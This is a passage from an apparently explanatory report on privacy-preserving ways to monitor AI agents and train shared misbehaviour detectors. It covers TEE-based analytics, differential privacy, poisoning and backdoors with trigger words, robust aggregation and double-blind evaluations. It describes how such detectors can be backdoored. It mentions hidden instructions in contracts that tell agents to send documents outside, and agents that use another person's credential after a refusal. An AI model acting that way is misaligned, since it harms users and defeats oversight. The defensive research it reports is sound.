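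Outsiders can check the fingerprints against the source code in Google's public repositories, which *Parfait* describes (Kiddon and Eruvbetine, 2025). The log doesn't stop Google from publishing a policy that allows a harmful program, so the protection depends on somebody noticing such a policy.

The policy fixes the privacy parameters but not the language model's prompt, which analysts supply when they start a job and can change as often as they like. They could ask for each note's topic one week and whether the speaker sounds ill the next, and the log would look the same. Cheu and colleagues leave the prompt out of the policy because the DP guarantee holds for any prompt. But the guarantee only limits what the totals can reveal about one upload. A person who is happy to be counted under "Reminder" might still object to Google asking whether they sound ill, and cannot find out that it did.

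### Raw data no longer stays on the phone

Van Overveldt and Ramage describe the older form of federated analytics, in which raw data stays on the phone and only a short message with a specific purpose leaves it. Phones running Recorder instead upload the full transcript in encrypted form. Cheu and colleagues give two reasons for the change: models small enough for a phone classify less accurately, and running them can slow the phone down.

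This makes a failure of the hardware more serious. Attackers who broke into the server under the old arrangement might have learned that a phone reported one reminder, but if they extract the TEE's keys before they expire, they also get the client's name and address. Researchers have already attacked the signing keys of both Intel and AMD processors.

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, needs to learn new words that many people type without learning private ones. Previously, phones added noise to their own data, which gave an ε of 10 per day against a server that examined individual uploads. Finding words took weeks and often failed in less common languages. With the new system, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days at an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. At that ε, an attacker's 50% suspicion about what a device contributed can rise to at most 75%, compared with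 99.995% at an ε of 10. Unlike the old guarantee, however, the new one depends on the TEE hardware remaining secure.

Google has since extended the system from counting to training models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) presents a design in which phones upload encrypted data once and approved programs train on it later, so training no longer has to wait for phones to come online. Gboard's models now train faster and are more accurate, with smaller privacy budgets. A federation of agent operators could train a detector this way without exchanging model updates, but each operator would have to send its encrypted traces off its premises.

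### Limiting what one upload can add

Noise can hide an upload's contribution only if the contribution has a maximum size. Suppose a phone reports three failed summaries and four failed translations. Cheu and colleagues use four kinds of limit:

| Limit on | Value for this phone |
|---|---|
| Number of categories | 2 |
| Largest count in any category | 4 |
| Total over all categories | 7 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

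An analyst needs only some of the four, depending on the type of noise and whether the categories are known in advance. If the limit on the total is 7, Laplace noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of about 10 in each category. With a limit of 1, the standard deviation falls to 1.4, but the system discards six of this phone's seven failures. A good limit depends on how many failures phones usually report, which the analyst is still trying to find out.

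The system therefore sets the limits automatically. It sets aside a small random share of the uploads and estimates the 83rd percentile of their contributions, the value that 83% of uploads don't exceed. It then uses that value as the limit when counting the remaining uploads. Each upload is used in only one of the two steps, so the overall ε stays the same. Cheu and colleagues chose the 83rd percentile because it can be estimated from relatively few uploads. The estimate has a 90% chance of falling between the 73rd and 93rd percentiles.

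Their formulas imply that setting one limit at ε = 1 requires about 5,000 uploads. That many are easy to collect from phones. A federation of 20 operators could collect that many only if the privacy unit were a run or a user, because it would have just 20 uploads if the unit were a whole organisation.

A limit at the 83rd percentile can also badly understate problems that a few users have very often. Suppose 95 of every 100 phones report one failure each and the other five report 50 each. The true total is 345 failures per 100 phones, but the limit will almost certainly be 1, so the published total will be about 100 per 100 phones, and the five phones with a serious fault will hardly affect it.

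The percentile estimate needs its own noise, because an exact estimate could reveal a single person's data. Cheu and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Alice, who contributes either to the category "normal" or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with both. When the system sorts the 100 uploads by number of categories, Alice's is the 83rd, so a limit of 1 means she has no embarrassing entry and a limit of 2 means she has one. Keeping the limit secret would not be enough, because the attacker knows every other upload, can subtract them from the published totals, and can judge from the size of the remaining noise which limit the system used.

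### How much the system handles today

Recorder uploads only a subset of transcripts, and only from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) published the resulting distribution of topics at ε = 1 in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. They call this guarantee "user-level", but the privacy unit is a single upload, so the term is accurate only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. Google plans to put a hidden identifier in each upload so that programs inside the TEE can group each user's uploads.

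The design goal is to handle billions of uploads a day. Tandon reported in June 2026 that the production jobs using a language model ran only on CPUs, without accelerators such as GPUs. These jobs used a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and processed up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. At that size, a billion uploads would take about 10,000 batches. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the design goal also covers simple counts that need no language model, but speed and memory clearly limit how much text the system can process with one.

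Better hardware may soon ease this limit. In November 2026, Google announced a TEE-protected version of its own AI accelerator. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the company is offering it to regulated businesses and governments that want to train agents on private data. Accelerators would allow models with more than 20 billion parameters to read the transcripts. They would also help with Lagzdin and Ramage's proposal to have a second model inside the TEE rate the summaries that Recorder produces. This would directly monitor an AI system's quality, but Tandon still listed it as future work.

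Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not protect against side channels, including the length of the encrypted data, the timing of programs and the pattern of memory accesses. Length alone can distinguish the transcript of a two-hour meeting from that of a reminder. Memory patterns are a greater concern because a language model reads each transcript, and researchers have used such patterns to reconstruct prompts on protected Intel machines. Recorder's data goes to AMD machines, where that exact attack might not work. DP does not protect against an attacker who observes the processing.

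### SafetyCore: measuring a safety classifier

The planned use closest to monitoring AI safety is in SafetyCore, an Android service that detects unwanted content on the phone and powers the sensitive-image warnings in Google Messages. Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 that SafetyCore would use Google's new one-message protocol to measure how well its classifiers work. The classifiers run on the phone and the protocol only adds up numbers, so SafetyCore, unlike Recorder, would not upload the content itself.

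The planned measurements include the true-positive rate, the share of unwanted images that the classifier catches. A phone can count its warnings, and if users often open an image anyway, that may suggest false alarms. But the true-positive rate also depends on how many unwanted images the classifier misses, which a phone can't count unless the user reports them. The announcement mentions only "metadata indicative of the effectiveness" of the tools and doesn't explain how it would reveal misses.

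There don't seem to be any results yet. Google Research's list of *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* posts, which runs to 5 October 2026, has no later title about SafetyCore. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, an undated help page, says the service doesn't send classification results to Google's servers. If the planned metadata includes those results, even encrypted, Google will have to change that page.

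### Urania: private summaries of stored chats

Chatbot conversations usually reach the provider's servers, so federated methods can't keep them local. Google's Urania, which Knop and Liu describe, instead limits what the published summaries reveal about any one conversation. A language model writes each summary from common keywords without seeing the conversations.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of quality on a public collection of chats by comparing its summaries with those of a simplified version of Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee, and calculating how many topics appeared in both. The total ε below is the sum of the privacy budgets for grouping the chats, measuring the groups, choosing a keyword list and counting keywords.

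| Setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting (ε = 5) gives a weak guarantee, because a suspicion of 50% can still rise to 99.3%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which.

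The language-model judges preferred Urania's summaries, but when they scored each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both systems averaged less than 1.4. The preference is therefore weak evidence that a safety team could use either system's summaries.

Urania has since been used on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. The study obtained about 800 groups and reported statistics with a total ε of at most 0.04, without anyone looking at a prompt or an image. The noise matters less with more data. Random sampling probably helps too, because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the result. For example, if a computation has an ε of 1.6 but includes each conversation with a probability of only 1%, the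 overall ε is about 0.04.

This guarantee also covers one conversation rather than one user, but the difference matters less because ε is so small. For a user with 50 conversations, ε would still be at most 2.

The study's main drawback for monitoring is that it shows what people asked for, not what Gemini produced. The closest thing to a measure of failure is how often users discarded an image and started again with nearly the same prompt. In the groups about social media trends, this was about twice as common as asking for a small change. Users may have started again because the first image was bad, or because they enjoyed making several. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not read the conversations, so they could not find out which, or check whether the model had classified the conversations correctly.

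### Linking one count to another

Separate counts don't show which facts occur together. A federation might learn that 2% of runs had a failed login and that 30% used a certain payment tool, but not whether the failures occurred with that tool. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by releasing an artificial table. Combinations of categories occur in it about as often as in the real data, with noise added for privacy, and no row describes a real conversation. Analysts can then ask new questions of the table without using more of the privacy budget.

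SHIP also deals with categories too rare to pass the release threshold. A language model uses the categories that did pass to suggest others that might belong with them, and the system then counts those too. This could add "used somebody else's credential" to a list before any operator had reported it often enough to pass, but only if the model suggests it.

On public chat data, an AI agent that saw only SHIP's output answered factual questions correctly 12.7 percentage points more often than it did with the best alternative. Questions about long sequences of changing topics remained difficult. Agent traces are long sequences, so this weakness would affect monitoring more than it affects most studies of chatbots.

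### Meta's and Apple's systems

Meta's Papaya also uses TEEs on the server and has separate systems for analytics and training. According to Cheu and colleagues, Papaya differs from Google's system in which kinds of computation it supports, how it schedules them, and how outsiders can verify its privacy.

Apple's early system used local DP. To make the totals more accurate, *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a form of distributed DP in which each phone adds only a small share of the noise.

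Apple also runs language models on protected servers in Private Cloud Compute, and Meta does so for WhatsApp. Those services answer individual users' requests and don't produce statistics about them.

### What counts would reveal about agents

Counts show changes in common behaviour well. Suppose the share of agent runs that end in a refusal rises from 2% to 3% after a model update. In a batch of 100,000 runs, that is 1,000 more refusals, so DP noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 is negligible. An operator could learn within days that the update had changed something, and could compare refusals across tools or languages if the query counted them separately.

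When failures are rare, the classifier's mistakes can be a much bigger problem than the noise. At the rate from Anthropic's July review, one in 23,500, a batch of 100,000 runs would contain about four real cases. A classifier that wrongly flags one safe run in 1,000 would add about 100 false ones. Even if the analyst knew that error rate exactly and subtracted the expected false alarms, their actual number would vary by about ten from batch to batch, enough to hide the four real cases. In Google's system, nobody can open the flagged records to separate the real cases from the false ones.

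Agent traces are also much longer than voice notes. Tandon's example has about 70 words, and the average run in the collection by Kapoor and colleagues is roughly a thousand times as long. A model with 4 billion parameters that can recognise a reminder in a voice note may not detect that an agent found a password in step 4 and used it in step 5. Splitting the trace into short pieces would make the job faster but could put those two steps in different pieces.

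Operators could avoid some of these problems because their servers, unlike phones, can run a large classifier. The accounting firm could classify its own traces, have an employee read the flagged ones, and contribute only the corrected count. The traces would stay at the firm, and the total would exclude the false alarms the employee caught. But the other operators would have to trust the firm to count its own failures honestly.

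## Dishonest participants and corrupted data

An operator that counts its own incidents or trains a detector can send back any number or parameters it likes. Nobody else can check these against the traces, because the purpose of federating is to keep the traces private. An operator might lie to hide its failures or harm a competitor, or an intruder who controls its server might send false results. Honest operators can also corrupt a detector if they train it on text that an attacker wrote.

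### False updates, sizes and scores

Suppose five operators send the changes 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50 for one parameter, and only the last is dishonest. The average is 10.8, about ten times what any honest operator sent.

Damage on this scale would probably show up in the next test of the detector. A backdoor is harder to notice because the detector works normally on most traces but gives a low score to any trace containing a certain word or phrase, known as the trigger.

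An operator can also distort the result by overstating how many traces it has, even if its update is accurate. Federated averaging weights operators by the number of traces they declare, and within a domain FGLGuard, the detector of Yu and colleagues, also relies on declared sizes. In the earlier training example, the law office had 100 of 1,000 traces, so its unusual result of 0.10 had little effect on the shared result of 0.67. If it had declared 9,100 traces, it would have had 91% of the influence, and the shared result would have been 0.16. A cap on each operator's share would prevent this but would waste some of the data of operators that really are large.

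FGLGuard's alarm threshold is just as vulnerable, because the coordinator sets it from scores and labels that the operators report. On Agent-SafetyBench, the four operators together set aside about 88 safe traces, and the threshold must be high enough that at most eight of them raise an alarm. If one operator reported a score of 0.99 for nine safe traces, the threshold would have to rise above 0.99, and the detector would flag almost nothing.

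*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar weakness in systems that answer questions from documents held by several parties. ("Byzantine" participants are those that may send anything.) Hijacked language models that distorted only the calibration step caused a system based on plain averaging to miss its target for how often its candidate answers include the right one.

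### Fake participants

One company could also join under several names. If five fake operators join the four honest ones and all five send 50, most of the values are 50, and no rule that relies on the majority can recover the right answer. Training a detector therefore needs the same identity checks as secure aggregation, and Kale recommends that the coordinator prevent one organisation from joining as several participants.

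Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested an identity check that could help, although they designed it for agents that contact each other across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and the others reject any certificate that an issuer has signed for a different organisation. In their simulation, this rule stopped all such attacks, though 75% failed even without any checks. However, certificates can't be used to detect that two properly registered companies have the same owner.

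### Attackers who write into honest traces

An attacker can influence the detector without joining the federation. The travel agency's agents read emails from strangers, which end up in its traces. If an attacker plants a phrase that appears mostly in harmless emails, the detector may learn to treat it as a sign of safety, and the attacker can later use it in a malicious email. Where a language model labels the traces, hostile text might also cause it to mislabel them. Kale warns that training on such traces can carry an attack from one operator into the shared model.

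Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, measured how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. They fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter language models across ten simulated participants, all of them honest. Some of the training questions contained a trigger, in one case the word "Firstly", and were paired with a planted answer. When 2% of each participant's examples were poisoned, the model gave the planted answer to more than 70% of questions containing the trigger. At 6%, the rate was about 95%, and accuracy on ordinary questions had barely fallen.

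The attack was much weaker when it reached few participants. When planted examples made up 10% of each affected participant's data, the success rate was below 1% with one participant in ten affected and above 60% with four in ten. An attacker who sends the same email to many companies could easily reach four in ten. The models tested generated answers, and a detector that only gives a score might be easier or harder to mislead.

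Careful records of where labels and traces come from, known as provenance, offer some protection. Kale recommends separating trusted labels from untrusted content and rejecting training data from sources that don't meet the federation's policy. AgentDojo's labels, for example, come from a program, so persuasive hostile text cannot change them. The records also let an operator find and remove every trace from a source that turns out to be bad, then retrain.

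*FedDetox* (2026) proposes removing harmful text from the training data on each participant's device. That makes sense for a chatbot, but a misbehaviour detector has to learn from examples of harm, so filtering could remove the traces the detector needs most.

### Averages that resist outliers

The simplest defence against false updates is to limit the size of every update, which differential privacy requires anyway. If the limit is 2, the 50 counts as 2 and the average falls from 10.8 to 1.2. A dishonest operator can still send −2 in every round, which would pull the average down to 0.4.

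The median, or middle value, of the five changes is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03. To combine whole updates, the coordinator repeats either calculation for each parameter. Multi-Krum instead compares complete updates and averages the ones closest to their neighbours. In FLTrust, the coordinator computes its own update on a small set of trusted data, then gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction.

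Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two sets of images. Some attacks were meant to ruin the model, and others to plant a particular mistake. The table shows their averages for handwritten digits with one training step per round. With no attack, accuracy averaged 97% when participants had similar data and 94% when their data differed.

| Rule | Accuracy under sabotage, similar data | Accuracy under sabotage, different data | Planted mistake succeeds, similar data | Planted mistake succeeds, different data |
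|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% | 78% | 63% |
| Size limit | 83% | 62% | 78% | 65% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 75% | 58% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 21% | 39% |
| Multi-Krum | 70% | 46% | 12% | 44% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 20% | 20% |

The median worked well against sabotage when participants had similar data, but was little better than the plain average when their data differed. The size limit did nothing against planted mistakes, which can be introduced through updates of ordinary size. Only FLTrust worked well in all four columns, and its trusted data came from the same distribution as the participants' data. A federation of operators might have only public benchmark traces to use as trusted data. On colour photographs, the median's accuracy under sabotage fell less, from 71% to 61%, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for participants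 whose data differ.

In tests on language models, Zhao and colleagues found that Krum, which keeps only the single most central update, and a second defence held the planted answer's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had planted examples. A third defence did not, and all three failed once most participants were affected. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling such defences "fundamentally ineffective". However, the participants had similar data, which is the easiest condition for these defences.

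Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, trained adapters for two small language models with five honest participants and two malicious ones. The malicious participants kept their updates close to the shared model to avoid detection. Multi-Krum gave the malicious updates full weight in some rounds. FLTrust, the best method in the image tests, could not distinguish malicious participants from honest ones. FoolsGold, which looks for participants whose updates are suspiciously similar, suppressed both attackers but also excluded one honest participant for most of the 50 rounds.

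Li and colleagues propose a method that compares updates in groups and over time. It excluded both attackers and kept all five honest participants. In sorting questions by topic, the smaller model's accuracy was 61% with this method, 60% with FoolsGold and 54% with Multi-Krum. Seven participants are too few to show how often the new method would exclude an honest one.

### The honest operator that looks like an attacker

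Suppose the law office is the only operator that has seen a new attack, in which instructions hidden in scanned contracts tell agents to send documents to an outside address. The other four operators send changes of 0.0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0 for the parameter that would detect it, and the law office sends 0.8. The plain average is 0.16, so the detector starts to learn about the attack. The trimmed mean is 0.03 and the median is 0.0.

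Here the coordinator sees four similar values and one far away, much as it did with the dishonest 50. With five operators, the median won't properly reflect the attack until three of them have encountered it, and by then a shared warning is much less useful. A size limit keeps the law office's contribution, because 0.8 is an ordinary size for an update, but this defence failed against planted mistakes.

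The law office could instead use the separate reporting route for serious incidents and send the other participants an edited example of the attack. Each could check the example, add it to its own training data and send an update that agrees with the law office's.

### Testing before release

According to Kale, robust aggregation does not replace testing the finished model. The operators could compare each new detector with the previous version on their own labelled traces, and go back to the previous version if the new one does worse. These tests should catch sabotage and large honest mistakes.

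They are much less likely to catch a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one trace in 10,000, a test set of 400 traces has about a 4% chance of containing it. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned could have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

### Privacy hides what the checks need

If the five operators use secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of their changes, 54. It can't calculate the median, compare the updates or find out which operator sent the 50. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tries to recognise malicious participants from their adapters alone, so it has the same difficulty if the coordinator can't see each adapter. Kale describes three ways to deal with this conflict between hiding updates and checking them. The table includes two versions of the third.

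| Approach | What it assumes | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only the total and the finished model | The tests resemble real use | Obvious damage | Nobody can identify the culprit, so a whole round may be lost |
| Let one inspector see every update | The inspector is honest and nobody hacks it | Unusual updates, and who sent them | The inspector can try to reconstruct traces |
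| Prove limits on hidden updates | The proofs are sound and those who check them follow the rules | Updates that break the limits | More computing, and false updates within the limits pass |
| Inspect updates inside a TEE | The hardware is secure and outsiders have read the code | Whatever the inspection program looks for | Nobody can open a flagged update to see if it was honest |

A coordinator that checks only totals could learn more by dividing the operators into groups. With 25 operators in five groups, it would see five totals and could take the median of the group averages. But one dishonest operator corrupts its whole group's total, and each honest operator's contribution is hidden in a total of five instead of 25. When Zhang and colleagues tested several rules on handwritten digits, a related method called bucketing had the lowest average accuracy under sabotage, below even plain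 averaging.

*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues, 2026) simulated a trusted inspector with ten participants and a small model that predicts people's income. The inspector's anomaly check flagged every update from two attackers, who reversed and tripled their updates. It also flagged 9.7% of honest updates when participants' data differed. Catching the attackers did not improve the model's accuracy, which was 84.0% with the inspector and 84.1% with plain averaging, so this was an easy test.

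The system's other checks affected many more honest participants. In the last round, over five runs with differing data, the system excluded 15 of 50 honest participants and reduced the influence of another 26. It excludes any participant whose updates look anomalous two rounds in a row. The law office's updates might look anomalous for as long as it was the only operator to have encountered the new attack.

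A program inside a TEE can inspect the updates without giving a person access to them, and can calculate a median or run FLTrust. However, it relies on hardware that researchers have repeatedly broken, and it doesn't make honest outliers any easier to recognise. Whichever approach a federation chooses, Kale would have it record the choice in the task's settings and state the remaining risk of poisoning.

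### What a validity proof can show

A validity proof shows that a hidden contribution follows a rule. Verifiable distributed aggregation functions, or VDAFs, are a draft standard for computing totals with such proofs. Each participant splits its number into random-looking parts and sends them to different servers. For example, the accounting firm could split its count of 5 into 62 and 43, which add up to 5 modulo 100. Each server adds the parts it receives from all participants, and combining the servers' totals reveals only the overall sum.

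Suppose each operator should contribute 1 if it has seen a certain incident and 0 if it hasn't. Without a check, a dishonest operator could submit 40. With a VDAF, it must also prove that its hidden number v satisfies

v × (v − 1) = 0

which is true only for 0 and 1. The servers check this together without learning v. For larger counts, an operator can submit binary digits and prove that each is 0 or 1. Three digits allow any count up to 7. For an update, it could prove that the squares of all the parameters add up to no more than the agreed limit. The contributions stay private as long as at least one server keeps its parts secret, but the check is reliable only if all the servers follow the protocol.

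The proof does not show that the number is true, so an operator that has seen the incident can submit 0 with a valid proof. The updates (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) both have a length of 1, so both pass a limit of 1 even though they push the detector in opposite directions.

The size of model updates is another open problem. The IETF's measurement protocol that uses VDAFs is meant for small statistics, while FGLGuard's update has half a million numbers and adapters often have millions. Kale asks other engineers whether existing VDAFs, or a new one, could handle updates this large.

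A proven size limit is more useful when combined with differential privacy for whole organisations, because the bound on what a detector can learn from one honest operator also limits the harm one dishonest operator can do. But the bound weakens quickly if dishonest operators cooperate. At ε = 1, three of them could raise the chance of missing a given attack from 5% to 100%.

### Operators that under-report

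Suppose the accounting firm, the travel agency and the law office have 5, 7 and 9 unsafe traces, but the law office reports none. The total is then 12 instead of 21, and secure aggregation hides which numbers the operators reported, including the zero. The law office may misreport because it fears that customers or regulators will learn its count, even if the federation promises to keep it private.

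Honest operators can also under-report. Anthropic's first search of its own test runs missed an incident that a wider search found two months later. If two operators each have ten incidents, and one finds nine while the other finds two, the more careful operator looks worse. Comparing operators would therefore discourage them from searching thoroughly.

Janardhan and colleagues tested a related kind of lie. Two participants added 0.25 to the fairness and consistency scores they reported for their models. The inspector caught all 250 false reports by recalculating the scores on its own data, but caught none when it trusted the reports. The full set of checks took 174 milliseconds per round, about 45 times as long as plain averaging. Recalculation was possible because the scores depended only on the submitted model and the inspector's data. An incident count depends on the operator's traces,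 so an inspector would have to read them to recalculate it.

An auditor could do that at the operator's premises, on a random sample. It could also arrange 20 unsafe test runs and see how many the operator reports. If the operator reports only five, it is probably missing or hiding most of its real incidents too. This works only if the operator can't tell the test runs from real ones. Attestation is less helpful, because it can prove that an operator ran the approved counting program but not that it gave the program all its traces.

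### Taking the detector without contributing

An operator can also pretend to train. If the travel agency had returned the starting value of 0.50 instead of 0.60 in the earlier training round, the shared result would have been 0.64 instead of 0.67. Even a coordinator that saw the agency's update could not be sure the agency was cheating, because an honest operator whose traces contain nothing new would send nearly the same update.

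Free-riding is tempting because the operator avoids the work of labelling its traces and reveals nothing about them in its updates. The federation could give the detector only to operators whose updates improve it, but to measure each operator's contribution, it would have to inspect individual updates or compare detectors trained with and without them. This rule would also exclude honest operators with few traces or no known incidents, even though they have the most to gain from a shared detector. A free-rider slows training but doesn't teach the detector anything false, so a federation with limited resources should probably look first for updates that do.

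## Running a platform across organisations

Somebody has to check who joins a federation, track the privacy budget and decide whether a new detector is good enough to use, because a training algorithm does none of this. Kale's draft divides the work among eight roles, and the duties of each role suggest what a dishonest holder could do.

| Role | Job | Harm it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Trains on its own traces | Send false updates |
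| Coordinator | Creates tasks, picks participants and distributes the model | Surround one participant with fake ones |
| Aggregation service | Combines the updates | Leave some out or invent a total |
| Privacy accountant | Adds up the privacy loss over all rounds | Understate it |
| Model registry | Stores each version and how it came about | Hand out a different model |
| Audit log | Records settings, rounds and decisions, but no traces or readable updates | Omit an event |
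| Policy authority | Sets the rules on membership, data use and release | Admit a fake member |
| Verifier (optional) | Checks attestation reports and signed records | Vouch for unapproved software |

Nik Kale of Cisco submitted the draft as an individual, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not endorsed it. The current version dates from July 2026 and expires on 3 January 2027. Several of its references still carry a reminder to verify them before submission. The draft lists the information the roles must exchange but defines no message format, so two companies could follow it and still build incompatible software.

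### From a proposed task to a released detector

Suppose a federation has 30 members, and the travel agency proposes training a detector for credential misuse. The policy authority confirms that the members' rules allow this, and the coordinator writes the settings. They cover the starting model, who may take part, the privacy unit and budget, the limit on each update, the minimum group size, the number of rounds, the data retention period, and the conditions for release. The coordinator must also specify which adversaries the task has to withstand.

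Every participant must be able to read the settings before it contributes, and must refuse the task if a required setting is missing or conflicts with its own policy. The law office might refuse because the task would train on the text of clients' contracts. The accounting firm might refuse because the privacy unit is a single record, which gives little protection to a patient who appears in 30 records. But a round in Kale's example needs at least 25 members, so six refusals would leave too few.

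In each round, a participant verifies the coordinator's identity and the settings, trains the model on its own traces, limits the size of its update and submits it. The update is valid for only one task, round and model version, so nobody can reuse it. The privacy accountant adds the round to its running total, the coordinator decides whether to apply the combined update, and the registry stores the new version. Kale recommends testing the model for memorised private data before releasing it. The release record lists the approver, the rounds that produced the model and the total epsilon.

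A participant normally can't tell whether the aggregation service included its update, dropped another participant's, or released a different model from the one the members trained. For federations that need more assurance, Kale proposes optional signed records of each round's settings, participants, combined update and privacy loss. Another record links the released model to those rounds.

Such records reveal only some kinds of cheating. In the earlier training round, three operators moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.67. If the aggregation service had secretly left out the law office's update, the weight would have moved to 0.73. The service could then sign a record with a combined change of +0.23 and a new weight of 0.73, and the arithmetic would be correct. The law office would notice if it were missing from the list of participants. If the service listed it anyway, the records alone would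 not reveal the omission, though the signed false record would be useful evidence if someone discovered the omission later. Kale asks other engineers whether naming the records and their signers is enough, or whether the draft must also define how to verify them.

### Three deployment modes

Kale lists three ways to deploy the architecture and says that their trust assumptions differ, but doesn't compare them. The comparison below follows from the roles.

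| Mode | Invented example | Whom members must trust |
|---|---|---|
| One company, many customers | A software company runs bookkeeping agents for 300 firms | The company, in nearly every role |
| Several organisations, one coordinator | A trade association coordinates 30 accounting firms | The association to choose groups fairly, and whoever runs the aggregation service to add correctly |
| Separate coordinators, one aggregation service | Trade associations in five countries combine their members' updates | Their own association, the shared service, and the other associations' checks on who joins |

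In the first mode, federated learning mainly protects the customers from one another. If the software company already stores their traces and can read them, hiding the updates from it adds little protection.

The second mode fits the accounting firm best, as long as different organisations run the coordinator and the aggregation service. Kale warns that a dishonest coordinator can do more damage if it also runs the aggregation service. The third mode limits how many participants one coordinator can isolate, but a fake member admitted in one country could still corrupt the detector in all five.

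### Sending an auditor's code to the data

Other platforms let outside auditors send approved queries to the data instead of training a shared model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes several such audits that used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data for writing and testing their code. The researchers wanted to know whether the recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion reviewed the question and the code, then let the code run on the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the real data, the two sides avoided a long legal review.

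An auditor could study agents in the same way, for example by counting the runs in an operator's logs in which an agent logs in with somebody else's credential after a refusal. But Dailymotion supplied the data and could have rejected the question, which makes a favourable result less convincing. According to Beers and Toner, data owners could refuse any question in every PySyft deployment up to then. They suggest laws that compel companies to accept important research, and technical checks that would stop a company from deleting logs or substituting another model before an audit.

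A UK government case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, similarly criticises custom-built audit interfaces because a company can cite cost to refuse anything its interface doesn't support. PySyft accepts a much wider range of programs, but this doesn't help if the company withholds approval. A willing data holder can let outsiders examine even its training data, as the research group EleutherAI did with a non-public dataset in OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*.

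### Tests that neither side can see

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them may deliberately or accidentally train later models on them, and the test would then lose its value. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried running both the model and the questions inside a TEE. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so the trial tested the procedure without putting real secrets at risk.

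Google went further in August 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks and self-harm. The model processed the prompts inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) with one protected graphics processor, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. The paper reports no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

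Each side may also need to hide some of its code. PySyft can check that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers, and none that send data over a network. Hidden code could still conceal information in the results, so it also matters who receives them.

In the pilot, Google could not rewrite all its proprietary code to pass this check, so part of the code went uninspected. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) nevertheless states without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts.

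That statement depends on Google more than a double-blind test should. Trask and colleagues base their privacy argument on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding, but here the cloud provider is Google, the company AVERI wants to hide its prompts from. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from Intel machines, the type the pilot used, and Google has physical access to its own servers. The arrangement probably protects well against prompts slipping into training data by accident, but less well against deliberate spying. Running the test on another company's cloud would protect the prompts better.

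*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) judged that such methods needed significant efficiency improvements before they would suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Both assessments may be right, because the pilot used a single processor and the largest models need many linked together. Trask and colleagues leave linked processors to future work.

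OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also lists earlier pilots and partnerships with Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and Reddit. The trials with Anthropic and Google each paired one AI laboratory with outside evaluators. A shared monitor for incidents like those of 2026 would have to combine logs from different laboratories, which neither trial did.

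### Federated testing in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience of working together in this way. MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons, sends medical AI models to the hospitals that hold the patient data. Each hospital prepares its data to a common specification, runs the models and returns only the performance figures. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that a competition to outline brain tumours on scans used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

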